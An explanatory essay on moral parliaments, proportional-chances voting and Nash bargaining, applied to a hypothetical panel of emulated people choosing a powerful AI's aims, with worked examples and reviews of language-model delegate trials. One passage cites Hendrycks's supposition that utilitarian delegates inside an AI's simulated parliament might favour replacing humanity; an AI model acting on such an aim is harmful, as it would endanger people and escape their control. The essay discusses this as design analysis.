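# Moral parliaments and bargaining among emulated people

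## Emulated people, joint decisions and the vocabulary of bargaining

A moral parliament is an imagined assembly in which each delegate represents a different view of what matters, and the delegates negotiate and vote on what to do. A bargaining solution is a formula that picks one outcome from all those a group of parties could agree on. Philosophers proposed moral parliaments mostly for moral uncertainty, meaning one person's uncertainty about which moral theory is right, rather than about the facts. Economists and mathematicians developed bargaining solutions for ordinary bargainers, such as a firm and a union. Both are also relevant to a more speculative problem, in which engineers have reproduced several human minds in software, and these people must jointly decide what a powerful AI should pursue even though they disagree about what matters.

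Nobody has tried any of these rules on emulated people, because no emulated people exist. Philosophers' and economists' findings about moral theories and ordinary negotiators apply to them only by inference, and some of those inferences are shaky.

### What an emulated person would be

An emulated person is a particular human mind, reproduced in software closely enough to think and choose as that person would. The technology would be whole-brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original system when it gets the same inputs, and an emulation does so by running the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of biological detail.

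Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model picks up the author's style and opinions, and may be very convincing. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its author's brain. They also treat faithfulness as a separate matter of degree, so a model can qualify as an emulation and still be a poor one. An emulated person in the sense above has to be a faithful emulation.

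Nobody is close to building an emulated person. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) responded in September to online videos of "virtual flies" playing computer games by writing that "we have not uploaded flies". The videos start from a map of which neurons connect to which. That map omits the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each neuron. For humans, Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date, says it could take another 20 to 50 years, and expects the first emulations to be generic brains built from many people's data.

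An emulation of a generic brain could not serve as a delegate because it would not carry any particular person's values. A delegate would also need to be able to learn. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo on AI safety strategy, most demonstrations so far hold the strengths of the connections between neurons fixed, and a human emulation of that sort might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. Such a delegate could not remember offers made earlier in a negotiation.

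### Why an AI might take its aims from emulated people

Whoever builds a powerful AI has to give it a goal, and nobody has written down what people value in a form that one would trust such a system to follow literally. Some advocates of emulation suspect that no short description exists. A person's values may be about as complicated as her mind, in which case the only exact way to learn what she would endorse is to run the mind. Instead of describing her values, the builder could tell the AI to pursue whatever she would conclude given enough time and information to think. The diary example suggests why a mere imitation of her would not be good enough. An imitation is likely to go wrong on questions far from anything she has written or said, such as what to do with resources on a scale that no human has ever controlled.

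One doubt about this is timing. Schons initially hoped that AI models would share human values more closely if people could impart their own thought and behaviour to them directly, but is now less sure, given the speed of AI development. The memo is more pessimistic, and predicts that human emulation will come well after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). It estimates that even with such AI helping, the remaining physical work of preparing tissue, imaging it and testing the method on mice would take at least six months and quite possibly more than a year. But the memo covers only the initial transition to advanced AI. It explicitly sets aside a later role for emulations as a "ground-truth" for human values, and a panel that decides what an AI should ultimately pursue belongs to that later role.

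People may also have no settled answer for an emulation to copy. They may keep changing their minds, or reach different conclusions depending on whom they talk to and in what order. Their emulations would do the same.

If emulated people are to set an AI's aims, the main reason to use several rather than one very wise person is that an emulated person still has her own interests, friends and blind spots, and running on a computer doesn't make her care more about everybody else. Individuals with unchecked power have a poor historical record. If one emulated person sets the AI's aims, her peculiarities shape everything the AI does, whereas a panel (the group of emulated people who must reach one joint decision) includes somebody who might object. People outside the panel would presumably also find it easier to accept a decision from a group that included someone who thinks as they do.

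Using several delegates also helps protect against errors in emulation, but only if the errors affect delegates separately, as a bad scan of one brain would. According to the memo, small mistakes in the rules by which connections between neurons change would probably leave a person recognisable but alter their learning, emotional regulation and personality, much as chronic drug exposure might. The memo also predicts that researchers will work out these rules more or less once and then apply them to everybody, so a mistake would push every delegate in the same direction. The delegates might then agree with one another, and no voting or bargaining rule could detect the mistake.

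The drawback of a panel is that, unlike a single person, it needs a rule for making joint decisions. The choice of rule can affect the result as much as the delegates' values do.

### How a panel differs from a human committee

A delegate is someone who speaks for a set of values in a joint decision. Each delegate on a human committee exists once, remembers the last meeting and can keep her thoughts private, but an emulated delegate may be copied, have her memory of the meeting erased or have her thoughts read by others.

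*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) points out that anyone who had an emulation could easily make copies of it, since developing one would take vastly more computation than running it. A copy here is a second running instance of the same emulated person, which raises the question of whether a delegate who copies herself gets a second vote. Early copies would need a lot of hardware, however. The memo's estimate is 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips (the H100 is an Nvidia processor for AI data centres) to run one person at normal human speed, largely because the state of all the connections has to be held in memory. A panel of four would then need 40,000 to 160,000 chips. These hardware requirements also limit how much emulated people can be sped up, so delegates probably could not get through a century of discussion in an afternoon until hardware is cheaper.

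The ability to pause and reset delegates may matter more. If operators can save a delegate's state and reload it, they can ask her the same question many times, without her remembering earlier attempts, and find out whether her answer depends on which argument she heard first. This check isn't possible with a human committee. But an unscrupulous operator could also rerun a negotiation until a stubborn delegate happened to give way, and then keep only that run. Operators could also look inside a delegate, which might make bluffing harder, although having a complete record of someone's brain is not the same as being able to read her intentions in it.

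All this gives whoever runs the computers great power over the delegates. Bradley and Saad build their paper around a fictional emulation, Emma, whose makers confine her, watch her and modify her goals to make her safe. They argue that aligning a being who merits moral consideration is likely to wrong her deeply, including through systematic deception and wrongful destruction. Resetting or discarding delegates could count as wrongful destruction. Goal modification also undermines a panel's verdict, because if the operators can edit what the delegates want, the verdict is really the operators' own, however fair the procedure looks. Rules for joint decisions generally start from the delegates' values as they stand, so they don't protect against someone who tampers with those values beforehand.

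### Ada, Ben and 100 units

A small example introduces the rest of the vocabulary. Four emulated people must tell an AI how to divide 100 units of resources between two causes. Three share Ada's outlook and care only about the first cause, while the fourth has Ben's outlook and cares only about the second. The causes can be anything, as long as neither side benefits from resources given to the other's cause.

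Utility is a number for how much a delegate values an outcome. In the example, each outlook's utility is the square root of the units its cause receives, so 100 units give a utility of 10, 25 units give 5 and no units give 0. Returns therefore diminish, and the first 25 units add as much utility as the other 75. The square root also determines the delegates' attitude to risk, assuming, as is usual, that people rank gambles by their average utility. A coin toss between all 100 units and none has an average utility of 5, the same as a guaranteed 25 units, so either side would prefer any guaranteed share above 25 units to the toss.

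Now picture a sheet of graph paper. Distance to the right stands for the utility of Ada's outlook and height for the utility of Ben's. (Two directions will do for four people, since three of them want the same thing.) Every division of the resources is a point on the sheet:

- If Ada's cause gets everything, the point lies 10 to the right and 0 up.
- If Ben's cause gets everything, it lies 0 to the right and 10 up.
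- If Ada's cause gets 64 units and Ben's 36, it lies 8 to the right and 6 up.

The divisions that use all 100 units trace a quarter of a circle with radius 10, because the squares of the two utilities add up to 100. Divisions that leave some units unused fall inside the curve, and so does the coin toss, at (5, 5). The set of possible outcomes is the curve and everything inside it.

An outcome is Pareto-efficient if nobody can improve it for one delegate without making another worse off. Suppose the panel gives each cause 36 units and leaves 28 idle, so both outlooks have a utility of 6. Giving the idle units to Ada's cause would raise her side's utility to 8 and leave Ben's at 6, so the original plan was not efficient. Every point on the curve is efficient, including the two ends, where one side gets everything and the other nothing. Efficiency therefore rules out wasting resources but doesn't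 determine which point on the curve the panel should choose, which is what the delegates are arguing about.

The disagreement point is what each delegate gets if they reach no agreement. If the AI then does nothing, the point is in the bottom-left corner, at zero for both sides, and almost any deal is better. Suppose instead that failure sends 16 units to each cause and leaves the rest unused. The disagreement point moves to 4 and 4, and neither side has reason to accept less than 16 units. The range of acceptable deals shrinks to those that give Ada's cause between 16 and 84 units. Changing what happens when talks fail can therefore alter the bargain even if the talks never fail.

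Finally, a weight is the share of influence that a rule gives a delegate or an outlook. A rule that counts people gives Ada's outlook three quarters of the weight, while a rule that counts outlooks gives it half. Depending on the rule, a weight might be a number of votes, a share of the budget or a multiplier in a formula.

### Why different people's utilities have no common unit

Choosing the division with the largest sum of the two utilities is a problem because the zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by ten can change which division has the largest sum, even though Ben would still make the same choices and accept the same gambles.

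Total utility, however, depends on the scale used for each delegate. Suppose the panel can give Ada's cause 64 units and Ben's 36, or the reverse. On the original scales, the utilities are 8 and 6 under the first division and 6 and 8 under the second, so both total 14 and the panel would be indifferent. Multiplying Ben's scale by ten changes the totals to 68 and 86, so the division that favours Ben wins, although nothing about him or his cause has changed. Adding utilities therefore requires a reason for comparing Ben's scale with Ada's in a particular way, and the delegates' choices do not provide one. Pareto efficiency avoids this problem because it compares each delegate's position only with her own position under other outcomes.

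This is easy to forget in the example because both outlooks have the same formula. The shared square root means only that their returns diminish in the same pattern. Ben might care desperately about his cause and Ada only mildly about hers, and the formulas would still be the same.

Emulation might help a little, because researchers could measure and compare activity in the two brains. The comparison would be trivial for two copies of one person in the same state. For Ada and Ben, someone would still have to decide how much activity in one brain amounts to as much caring as a given amount in the other, which no instrument can measure.

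### Four rival rules

The main proposals for choosing among the possible outcomes differ in how they treat weights, disagreement and the missing common unit:

- In a moral parliament, delegates hold voting power in proportion to their weights, negotiate with one another and then vote.
- Under the Nash bargaining solution, the panel picks the outcome that maximises the product of the delegates' gains over the disagreement point.
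- With divided shares and trade, each delegate receives part of the resources to use as she sees fit, and delegates may swap whenever both sides gain.
- With a weighted sum, the panel puts everyone's utilities on a common scale, multiplies each by the delegate's weight and chooses the outcome with the largest total.

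## A parliament in which delegates negotiate and then vote

Bostrom (2009) introduced the moral parliament in a short blog post, *Moral uncertainty*, as advice for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how probable she thinks it is. The delegates bargain over various issues and then vote, and she does what they decide. Bostrom, who was working on the problem with the philosopher Toby Ord, offered the parliament as a metaphor that seemed roughly right but left much open.

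Bostrom's example is someone who gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism (the view that one should maximize total happiness). He expected her parliament to act selfishly most of the time, but to make concessions on the issues the utilitarian delegates care about most. She might donate part of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival and otherwise live for herself. Under ordinary majority voting, 90 egoists out of 100 would win every vote and have no reason to concede anything. Bostrom therefore added that the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes.

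Newberry and Ord (2021) developed the idea of a moral parliament more fully in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each moral theory gets seats in proportion to the person's credence (degree of belief) in it. Before voting on a motion, delegates can trade support on it for support on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option, and a lottery picks the winner with probabilities equal to the vote shares. They call this proportional chances voting. The odds are the same as under a random dictator, but they avoid that name because the delegates may all have voted for the same compromise before the draw.

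The lottery gives a minority bargaining power. If 51 delegates face 49 under majority rule, the 51 can ignore everybody else. Under the lottery they have a 49% chance of losing, and each opponent they persuade to vote for an option the 51 can accept reduces that chance by one percentage point. Even a bloc of 90 faces a one in ten chance of an outcome it may hate, so it has a reason to ask the other ten what they would accept instead.

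The method also needs no common unit of utility. Delegates can't gain seats by claiming to have more at stake than others. They can only concentrate their existing influence on the issues they care about most.

### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord illustrate the method with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Her credence is divided among four moral views, which gives her a parliament of 100 delegates:

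| Moral view | Delegates | Permissible dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare (only human welfare counts) | 40 | Pork pie |
| Vertebrate Welfare (pigs count, clams hardly at all) | 30 | Linguine |
| Animal Welfare (all animals count) | 10 | Lentil curry |
| No Pork (eating pork is always wrong) | 20 | Linguine or curry |

Kira would order the pie if she followed the view she finds most probable, and the linguine if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, since she thinks there is a 50% chance that it is. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry, although she gives only a 30% chance that it is permissible. Sixty delegates are firmly against the pie and ten are firmly against the linguine, while nobody objects strongly to the curry. The Animal Welfare delegates therefore have a reason to bargain votes away from the linguine, as does everyone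 outside Human Welfare with the pie.

They acknowledge that the case has too little detail for a formal verdict, and they don't describe the deal that would produce the curry. Such a deal is hard to construct. The Human Welfare delegates rank curry last, so a guaranteed curry is worse for them than any lottery. The Vertebrate Welfare delegates slightly prefer linguine to curry, and switching their votes to curry would not make the pie any less likely. If this dinner is the only motion and these are the only dishes, neither group has a reason to vote for curry. Somebody would have to offer them something else, such as a fourth dish or votes on a later motion. Newberry and Ord's rules allow both, but then Kira's dinner depends on what else is on the parliament's agenda.

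### What the lottery gives Ben

In the running example, majority voting lets Ada's three delegates give all 100 units to their own cause without speaking to Ben. Under proportional chances voting, if nobody compromises, Ada's cause has a 75% chance of getting everything and Ben's has a 25% chance. The expected utility is then 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 for Ada's side and 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 for Ben.

All four delegates would prefer some guaranteed splits to the lottery. Ada's side prefers a split if the square root of its share exceeds 7.5, which requires more than 56.25 units. Ben's side needs a square root above 2.5, or more than 6.25 units, which leaves less than 93.75 for Ada's cause. Any split that gives Ada's cause between 56.25 and 93.75 units is therefore better for both sides. For example, giving 75 units to Ada's cause and 25 to Ben's yields utilities of about 8.7 and 5.

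The voting rule doesn't determine which deal within that range is adopted. If only one deal were proposed, all four would vote for it whether it gave Ben 7 units or 43. Which deal is proposed depends on factors the rule doesn't specify, such as who makes the last offer and who can wait without losing much. Greaves criticizes Bostrom's version on these grounds in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, since it specifies neither a bargaining procedure nor a voting procedure. She uses the Nash bargaining solution to determine the outcome.

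The two sides have a range of splits to bargain over only because returns diminish. If each side's utility equalled the number of units its cause received, the lottery would be worth 75 to Ada's side and 25 to Ben. A 75 to 25 split would match the lottery for both, and any other split would leave one side worse off. A delegate who thinks the hundredth unit does as much good as the first gains nothing from certainty, so the lottery gives her no reason to compromise over resources.

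To compromise, delegates also need something to divide or trade. Greaves considers a person with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and marginally better than abstaining, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. With only those two options, nothing is better for both sides than the lottery, so Greaves's version of the parliament tells the person to eat meat with probability 90%, however terrible that is on the view that it is wrong. The stakes affect the parliament's decision only when there are enough options or issues for delegates to give way on one thing and gain on another.

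Newberry and Ord make a stronger claim for compromise, which the lottery partly undermines. They imagine two theories, under each of which the other's favourite option is barely tolerable, and they find it intuitive that a middling option would be more appropriate than either extreme. Suppose one extreme scores 10 on the first theory and 1 on the second, the other extreme scores 1 and 10, and the compromise scores 5 on both. No weighted sum would select the compromise, and Newberry and Ord count this against weighted sums. But if the two theories have equal numbers of delegates, a lottery between the extremes averages 5.5 for each side, so delegates who rank gambles by their average score would reject the compromise too. They would accept it only if they disliked risk even more than their utilities already imply. Ada and Ben avoid this problem because their possible outcomes form a curve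 that bulges well beyond the straight line between its two ends.

Delegates can gain by agreeing to a compromise and then voting against it. Suppose all four delegates promise to vote for the 75 to 25 split, but Ben secretly votes to give his own cause everything. He then has a three-quarters chance of 25 units and a one-quarter chance of 100, so his expected utility is 6.25 instead of 5. Ada's delegates can gain by cheating in the same way, and if everybody cheats, the result is the original lottery. Imaginary delegates may keep every promise, but emulated people would probably need open ballots, or software that submits an agreed set of votes together or not at all.

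### A lottery that only the delegates believe in

A lottery can pick an option that almost nobody supports. To avoid this and the general drawbacks of randomising, Bostrom proposed a deception that Newberry and Ord later adopted. The delegates negotiate and vote believing that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes always wins. The delegates still have a reason to compromise, and an unlucky draw never forces Kira to follow a theory she considers very improbable. Newberry and Ord admit that members of a real parliament would see through this, at least over time. But the delegates of moral theories are imaginary, so a philosopher can stipulate that they never find out.

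Emulated people would not automatically believe that a lottery weighted by votes decides each question. Whoever runs the panel would have to lie to them, and they might find out. Suppose the panel votes three to one on a series of questions and the majority wins every time. A real lottery would produce ten such wins in a row only about 6% of the time, and twenty in a row about 0.3% of the time. Some delegates might already know about the trick because they read about it before their brains were scanned.

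The deception harms the minority when talks fail. It does no harm when the delegates agree, since a unanimous compromise wins under either rule. Suppose Ada's side offers Ben 6 units, which have a utility to him of about 2.4. He expects 2.5 from the lottery, so he refuses. But there is no lottery, and he gets nothing. Had he known, he would have taken the 6 units. However, his bargaining power depends entirely on Ada's delegates believing in the lottery, because otherwise they would have no reason to offer him anything.

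Kira's parliament shows a different problem, which is that delegates who believe in the lottery may split the vote against the pie. The 20 No Pork delegates accept both linguine and curry, and they have no reason to care which they vote for if they believe the pie has a 40% chance either way. If they choose curry, the pie gets 40 votes and the linguine and curry get 30 each. Under the real rule, Kira then eats the pie, which 60 of her 100 delegates consider impermissible. The No Pork delegates could have prevented this by voting for linguine if they had known the real rule.

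Operators could keep emulated delegates ignorant by resetting them after every vote. But then a delegate could no longer give way on one vote in return for support on a later one, because the other delegates would forget the agreement. Bostrom's utilitarians got their donation through that kind of trade. Keeping delegates ignorant in this way would also be a case of the systematic deception that Bradley and Saad object to.

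The honest alternative is to actually hold the lottery. The panel would then have to accept that, if talks fail, Ben has a one in four chance of deciding alone what the AI pursues. Newberry and Ord wanted to avoid that kind of outcome, but the delegates would know the risk in advance, and it would be their reason for reaching a deal.

### Voting cycles and the size of each decision

The weakness that Newberry and Ord take most seriously is one that parliaments share with many voting systems. Suppose three theories have equal numbers of delegates and rank three options as follows:

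| Delegates | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First theory | A | B | C |
| Second theory | B | C | A |
| Third theory | C | A | B |

Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The parliament's preferences therefore form a circle, known as a Condorcet cycle. Ada and Ben can't produce one, because it requires at least three outlooks, none held by a majority, but a more varied panel could. Whoever sets the agenda would then have a lot of power, because the option that enters last always wins. If the panel first votes on A against B and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C and then brings in A, A wins.

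One remedy is to decide more things at once. Greaves shows how much this can help with the case of a person who has equal credence in utilitarianism and a common-sense morality. The person must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to reducing threats to humanity's survival or to the local needy. Utilitarian delegates would kill the one and donate to survival, and care far more about the donation. Common-sense delegates want the opposite on both, and care far more about not killing. On Greaves's scale, if both choices go the utilitarians' way, the result is worth +10 to them and −10 to the other side, and the reverse if both go the common-sense way. If each side wins on the issue it cares about most, both get +9. Deciding each question separately by an even lottery gives both sides an average of zero.

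Newberry and Ord conclude that a parliament that handles decisions one at a time can make a series of choices that every theory ranks below some other series. The problem shrinks as the parliament bundles more decisions, and disappears if it settles everything in one omnibus vote. But an omnibus vote on every choice in a person's life would be so complex that it would give her little or no practical guidance.

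To deal with this dilemma in practice, they recommend convening the parliament when common sense suggests it, for decisions with real moral stakes and reasonably clear options. In theory, they argue, some inconsistency is almost unavoidable for any method that resists fanaticism, the tendency of an improbable theory to dominate because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. They rely on the philosopher Nick Beckstead's result about ordinary uncertainty, which is that every approach is too reckless, too timid or inconsistent across choices.

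The practical reply works better for Kira than for a panel of emulated people. Kira can decide when a question deserves her parliament's attention, but on a panel somebody has to choose which questions come to a vote and how to group them. If majority preferences form a cycle, that person can determine the result. A panel that sets an AI's ultimate aims is also close to holding an omnibus vote already, since those aims affect everything the AI does afterwards. That gives the delegates the most room to trade, but they would have to compare whole futures that none of them could describe in much detail.

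### Trials with language models

Some researchers have used AI models as stand-ins for delegates, or proposed doing so. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, suggested that a powerful AI could simulate a moral parliament to decide how to act. In his example, the utilitarian delegates might want to replace humanity, while the Kantian delegates would adamantly oppose it. He claimed that such a parliament could help in combination with other methods, but not that it would guarantee good behaviour.

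In *Automated Parliaments*, Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023) designed a parliament in which language models represent deontology (the ethics of duties and rules), utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate writes an answer to a moral question, and the other delegates revise it in turn. Each delegate then scores every revised answer between 0 and 1, and the answer with the highest credence-weighted total wins. There is no vote, although the delegates believe that proportional chances voting will pick the winner.

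Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring. They gave the language models Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 example questions with scores that people had chosen, then asked for scores on 20 new questions. The models' errors were on average 57.3% smaller than those of the same models without the parliamentary set-up. But the comparison models were given no examples and had to match three different target scores with a single score, so they were bound to do badly. The result shows that language models can imitate scores for three moral theories, but not whether they can negotiate.

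In *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, an exploratory write-up from 2026, six delegates each proposed an amendment to every clause of a 37-clause set of principles for an AI. According to the project's page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, five delegates represented existing ethical traditions, including Kantian ethics and the Kyoto School of Japanese philosophy, and the sixth represented norms that advanced civilisations elsewhere might share. A synthesis step merged the amendments into one document, giving the sixth delegate a weight of either 10% or 90%.

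The experimenter then gave the documents to other AI models and asked them to choose between actions in 30 invented scenarios. Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the supposed cosmic norms 17 percentage points more often with the 90% version than with no document, and 15 points less often with the 10% version. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the rate changed by only 3 points with the 90% version. Most of these figures come from three runs. The results show that a delegate's weight can affect what some AI models later do, but the weight took effect when the amendments were merged, not through votes that delegates could trade.

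In *Negotiative Alignment*, Mushkani, Berard and Koseki (2025) studied disagreement among 35 Montreal residents, including wheelchair users, older people and LGBTQ residents. Some of the participants rated photographs of 20 streets. Discussion cleared up some factual misunderstandings, such as whether a street had ramps, but disagreements that came from people's identities and values persisted. If emulated people behave the same way, they will still need a decision rule even when given more time to talk.

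Mushkani and colleagues also built a small numerical prototype that gives more weight to groups whose ratings differ from the consensus. For one street, the unweighted average of six groups' inclusivity ratings was 2.07 out of 4, and the prototype raised this to 2.22 after one round and 2.20 after two. The participants had arrived at 2.6 in their own group discussion. The prototype has no language-model delegates, which Mushkani and colleagues propose as future work. A rule that rewards distance from the consensus would give real delegates a reason to exaggerate.

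The stand-ins in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) are the most like emulated people, because they represent particular individuals and not moral theories. The data came from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained language models to write the criticism that a given person would have written, based on that person's opinion and the draft, and tested them on 462 people whose data was not used in training.

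When these models replaced one person or the whole group, the revised statement scored about as well as the original on how much the participants would agree with it. Untrained models made it noticeably worse. However, another AI model estimated these scores, and Jarrett and colleagues say that people still need to check the results. The mediator also tended to disregard outlying criticisms, which makes a poor stand-in for one person look better than it is. On a panel, Ben would be the delegate with outlying views.

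These stand-ins also only have to lead to the same outcome as the person they replace. Jarrett and colleagues chose that standard because many differences in wording don't affect a group's decision. An emulated person has to behave as the original would in any situation, which is a stricter standard. A model that passes when it only has to comment on a draft might fail when it has to bargain, and the participants in this study never saw one another's comments or made offers.

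None of these trials combined negotiation with a lottery, so there is no evidence yet that majorities of AI delegates offer minorities better terms when they might lose the draw. Some evidence suggests that discussion alone can shift language models' judgments. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), models discussed moral scenarios in groups and then privately rated how acceptable a decision was on a scale from 1 to 7, while other models rated the scenarios alone. The groups' ratings were more utilitarian, for reasons mostly different from those in human groups. Operators could make the same comparison with an emulated person by also asking a copy of her who had missed the discussion.

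## The Nash bargain, which maximises the product of gains

Many guaranteed splits would suit both Ada's side and Ben better than a lottery weighted by votes, but the voting rule doesn't determine which one they should adopt. Economists had the same problem with trade. They could identify the deals that would benefit both buyer and seller, but not which one the two would strike. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) set out a few conditions that a reasonable answer should meet and proved that only one formula meets them all.

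Nash assumed two highly rational people who know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. Neither can affect the other without consent, so this version of his theory excludes threats.

### Nash's axioms

Economists call such conditions axioms. Nash's amount to four:

- The deal must be Pareto-efficient. This rules out giving each cause 36 units and leaving 28 idle.
- The deal must not depend on the arbitrary zero and unit of anybody's utility. This rules out choosing the largest total utility, which can favour a different deal once someone multiplies Ben's numbers by ten.
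- If the situation looks exactly the same from both sides, both sides must gain equally. This rules out favouring someone for her name, her seniority or her talent for haggling.
- If the parties would choose a certain deal from a long list, they must also choose it from any shorter list that still contains it. This rules out methods in which options that nobody would pick affect the result, such as working out each side's best hope and meeting halfway.

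The last axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the controversial one. Nash defended it by imagining two people who agree that some deal is fair and then promise not to pursue certain other deals. He thought they have no reason to change their minds as long as the promise doesn't exclude the deal they consider fair.

The only rule that satisfies all four axioms is to pick the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. To prove this, Nash rescales both utilities so that this deal gives each side a gain of exactly 1. No other deal can then have gains totalling more than 2, because some lottery between such a deal and the first one would have a product above 1. He then adds imaginary deals until the set of options is symmetric, keeping every total at or below 2. In this larger set, the only deal that satisfies efficiency and symmetry is the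 one that gives each side 1. By the fourth axiom, removing the imaginary deals does not change which deal is chosen.

Nash's example is a barter between Bill, who owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack, who owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Under the formula, Bill gives Jack everything but the box, and Jack gives Bill everything but the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so a rule that maximised the total would let Bill keep it. They would then gain 14 and 4, a product of only 56. But Bill's and Jack's values are on unrelated scales, so the larger total is no reason for Bill to keep the ball.

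### Adding weights and solving the example

The symmetry axiom is out of place if one side speaks for three people and the other for one. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, reports that a family of weighted rules satisfies the other three axioms. A weighted rule picks the deal that maximises

(u_A − d_A)^(p_A) × (u_B − d_B)^(p_B)

where u is a side's utility from the deal, d is its utility at the disagreement point, and p is its weight. The weights add up to 1.

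The formula shows why the rule needs no common unit. Adding 50 to all of Ben's utilities changes nothing, because the 50 appears in both u_B and d_B and cancels out. If Ben's weight is a quarter, multiplying his utilities by ten raises every deal's score by the same factor, about 1.78, so the same deal still wins.

Suppose that failure to agree leaves both causes with nothing, so both disagreement utilities are zero. (Other assumptions are possible, and they can change the answer.) Ada's outlook has a weight of three quarters and Ben's has one quarter. Cubing Ada's utility and multiplying by Ben's ranks the deals in the same order as the formula and gives rounder numbers:

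| Units for Ada's cause | Units for Ben's cause | Ada's utility cubed × Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 64 | 36 | 3,072 |
| 75 | 25 | 3,248 |
| 84 | 16 | 3,079 |
| 90 | 10 | 2,700 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum is at exactly 75 units for Ada's cause and 25 for Ben's. Moving one more unit from Ben's cause to Ada's would raise her side's utility by about 0.67% and lower Ben's by about 2%. Her side has three times the weight, so the two changes cancel out. Below 75 units, another unit for Ada's cause raises her side's utility by more, in weighted percentage terms, than it lowers Ben's, and above 75 it raises it by less. Treating the panel as four people with a quarter of the weight each gives the same answer, because three of them have identical utilities.

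Theorists have also derived Nash's formula from models of haggling. In one that Kıbrıs describes, two people take turns proposing a division, and delay makes any deal worth a little less to them. As they become more patient, their deal approaches the Nash solution. This partly answers Greaves's complaint that Bostrom's parliament has no bargaining procedure.

The 75 to 25 split depends on both sides having the same attitude to risk. If Ben keeps his square-root utility but Ada's utility equals the number of units her cause receives, the formula gives Ben about 14 units instead of 25. If Ada keeps the square root and Ben's utility equals his cause's units, he gets 40. Kıbrıs notes that in two-person bargaining, a party generally does better under this rule when its opponent is more averse to risk.

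This makes sense as a prediction, since a cautious negotiator will concede more to avoid a breakdown. It is harder to defend as a way to divide resources fairly. Ben's square root could mean that each additional unit does less for his cause than the last, or that he is nervous about gambles. The formula treats both cases alike, although the first might be a reason to send units elsewhere and the second seems a poor reason to give his cause less.

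Nash's original theorem covers two parties, but a panel could have many. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies cooperation among agents with different values and finds one extension of the theorem especially appealing. It replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with a stability condition. If some parties' results are fixed and the others renegotiate by the same rule, the others' results should not change. Suppose a third outlook, Cleo's, joins Ada's and Ben's, and all three have equal weights and square-root utilities. Each cause gets a third of the resources. If Cleo takes her third and leaves, Ada and Ben still split the remainder equally.

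Treutlein shows that, under the Nash solution, some of the parties can sometimes do better by leaving and acting on their own. Whether this is a danger on a panel depends on what a breakaway group could make the AI do.

### Compromise and caution

In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) study in more depth how the product rule behaves when the parties are moral theories, each weighted by a person's credence in it. They compare it with the usual proposal, a sum weighted by the same credences.

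In one of their examples, the first theory scores one option 1 and another 0, and the second theory does the opposite. Both theories give a third option 0.7. If failing to agree is worth 0 to both, the product rule selects this compromise for any weight between 0.3 and 0.7. On these scales, a weighted sum would select it over the same range, but would switch entirely to the stronger theory's favourite once that theory's weight passed 0.7. The product rule shifts gradually instead, so at Ada's weight of 0.75 it selects a lottery with a one in six chance of her favourite and a five in six chance of the compromise.

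The rule doesn't favour every compromise. In Newberry and Ord's case, it ranks an even lottery between the two extremes above the compromise, because the lottery has a higher expected value under both theories. With only two options and no compromise, the rule gives the same lottery as a random dictator, provided that disagreement is as bad as the worse option under each theory.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain the rule's behaviour with logarithms. The deal that maximises the weighted product of the gains also maximises the weighted average of their logarithms. A logarithm rises by the same amount every time a gain doubles, so raising Ben's gain from 1 to 2 counts for as much as raising it from 4 to 8. As a gain approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit. The rule therefore gives everyone some gain if any available deal would benefit everybody.

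This amounts to caution about which theory is right, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that it is the wrong kind of caution. They imagine James, who has a fixed sum to give to charity and is unsure whether reducing poverty or helping animals matters more. On each theory, the last pound does as much good as the first. Many people in James's position want to split the money, and under the product rule he should split it in proportion to his credences. But under the same rule it would be just as good for him to draw lots, with his credences as the odds, and give the whole sum to the winner. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy to draw lots.

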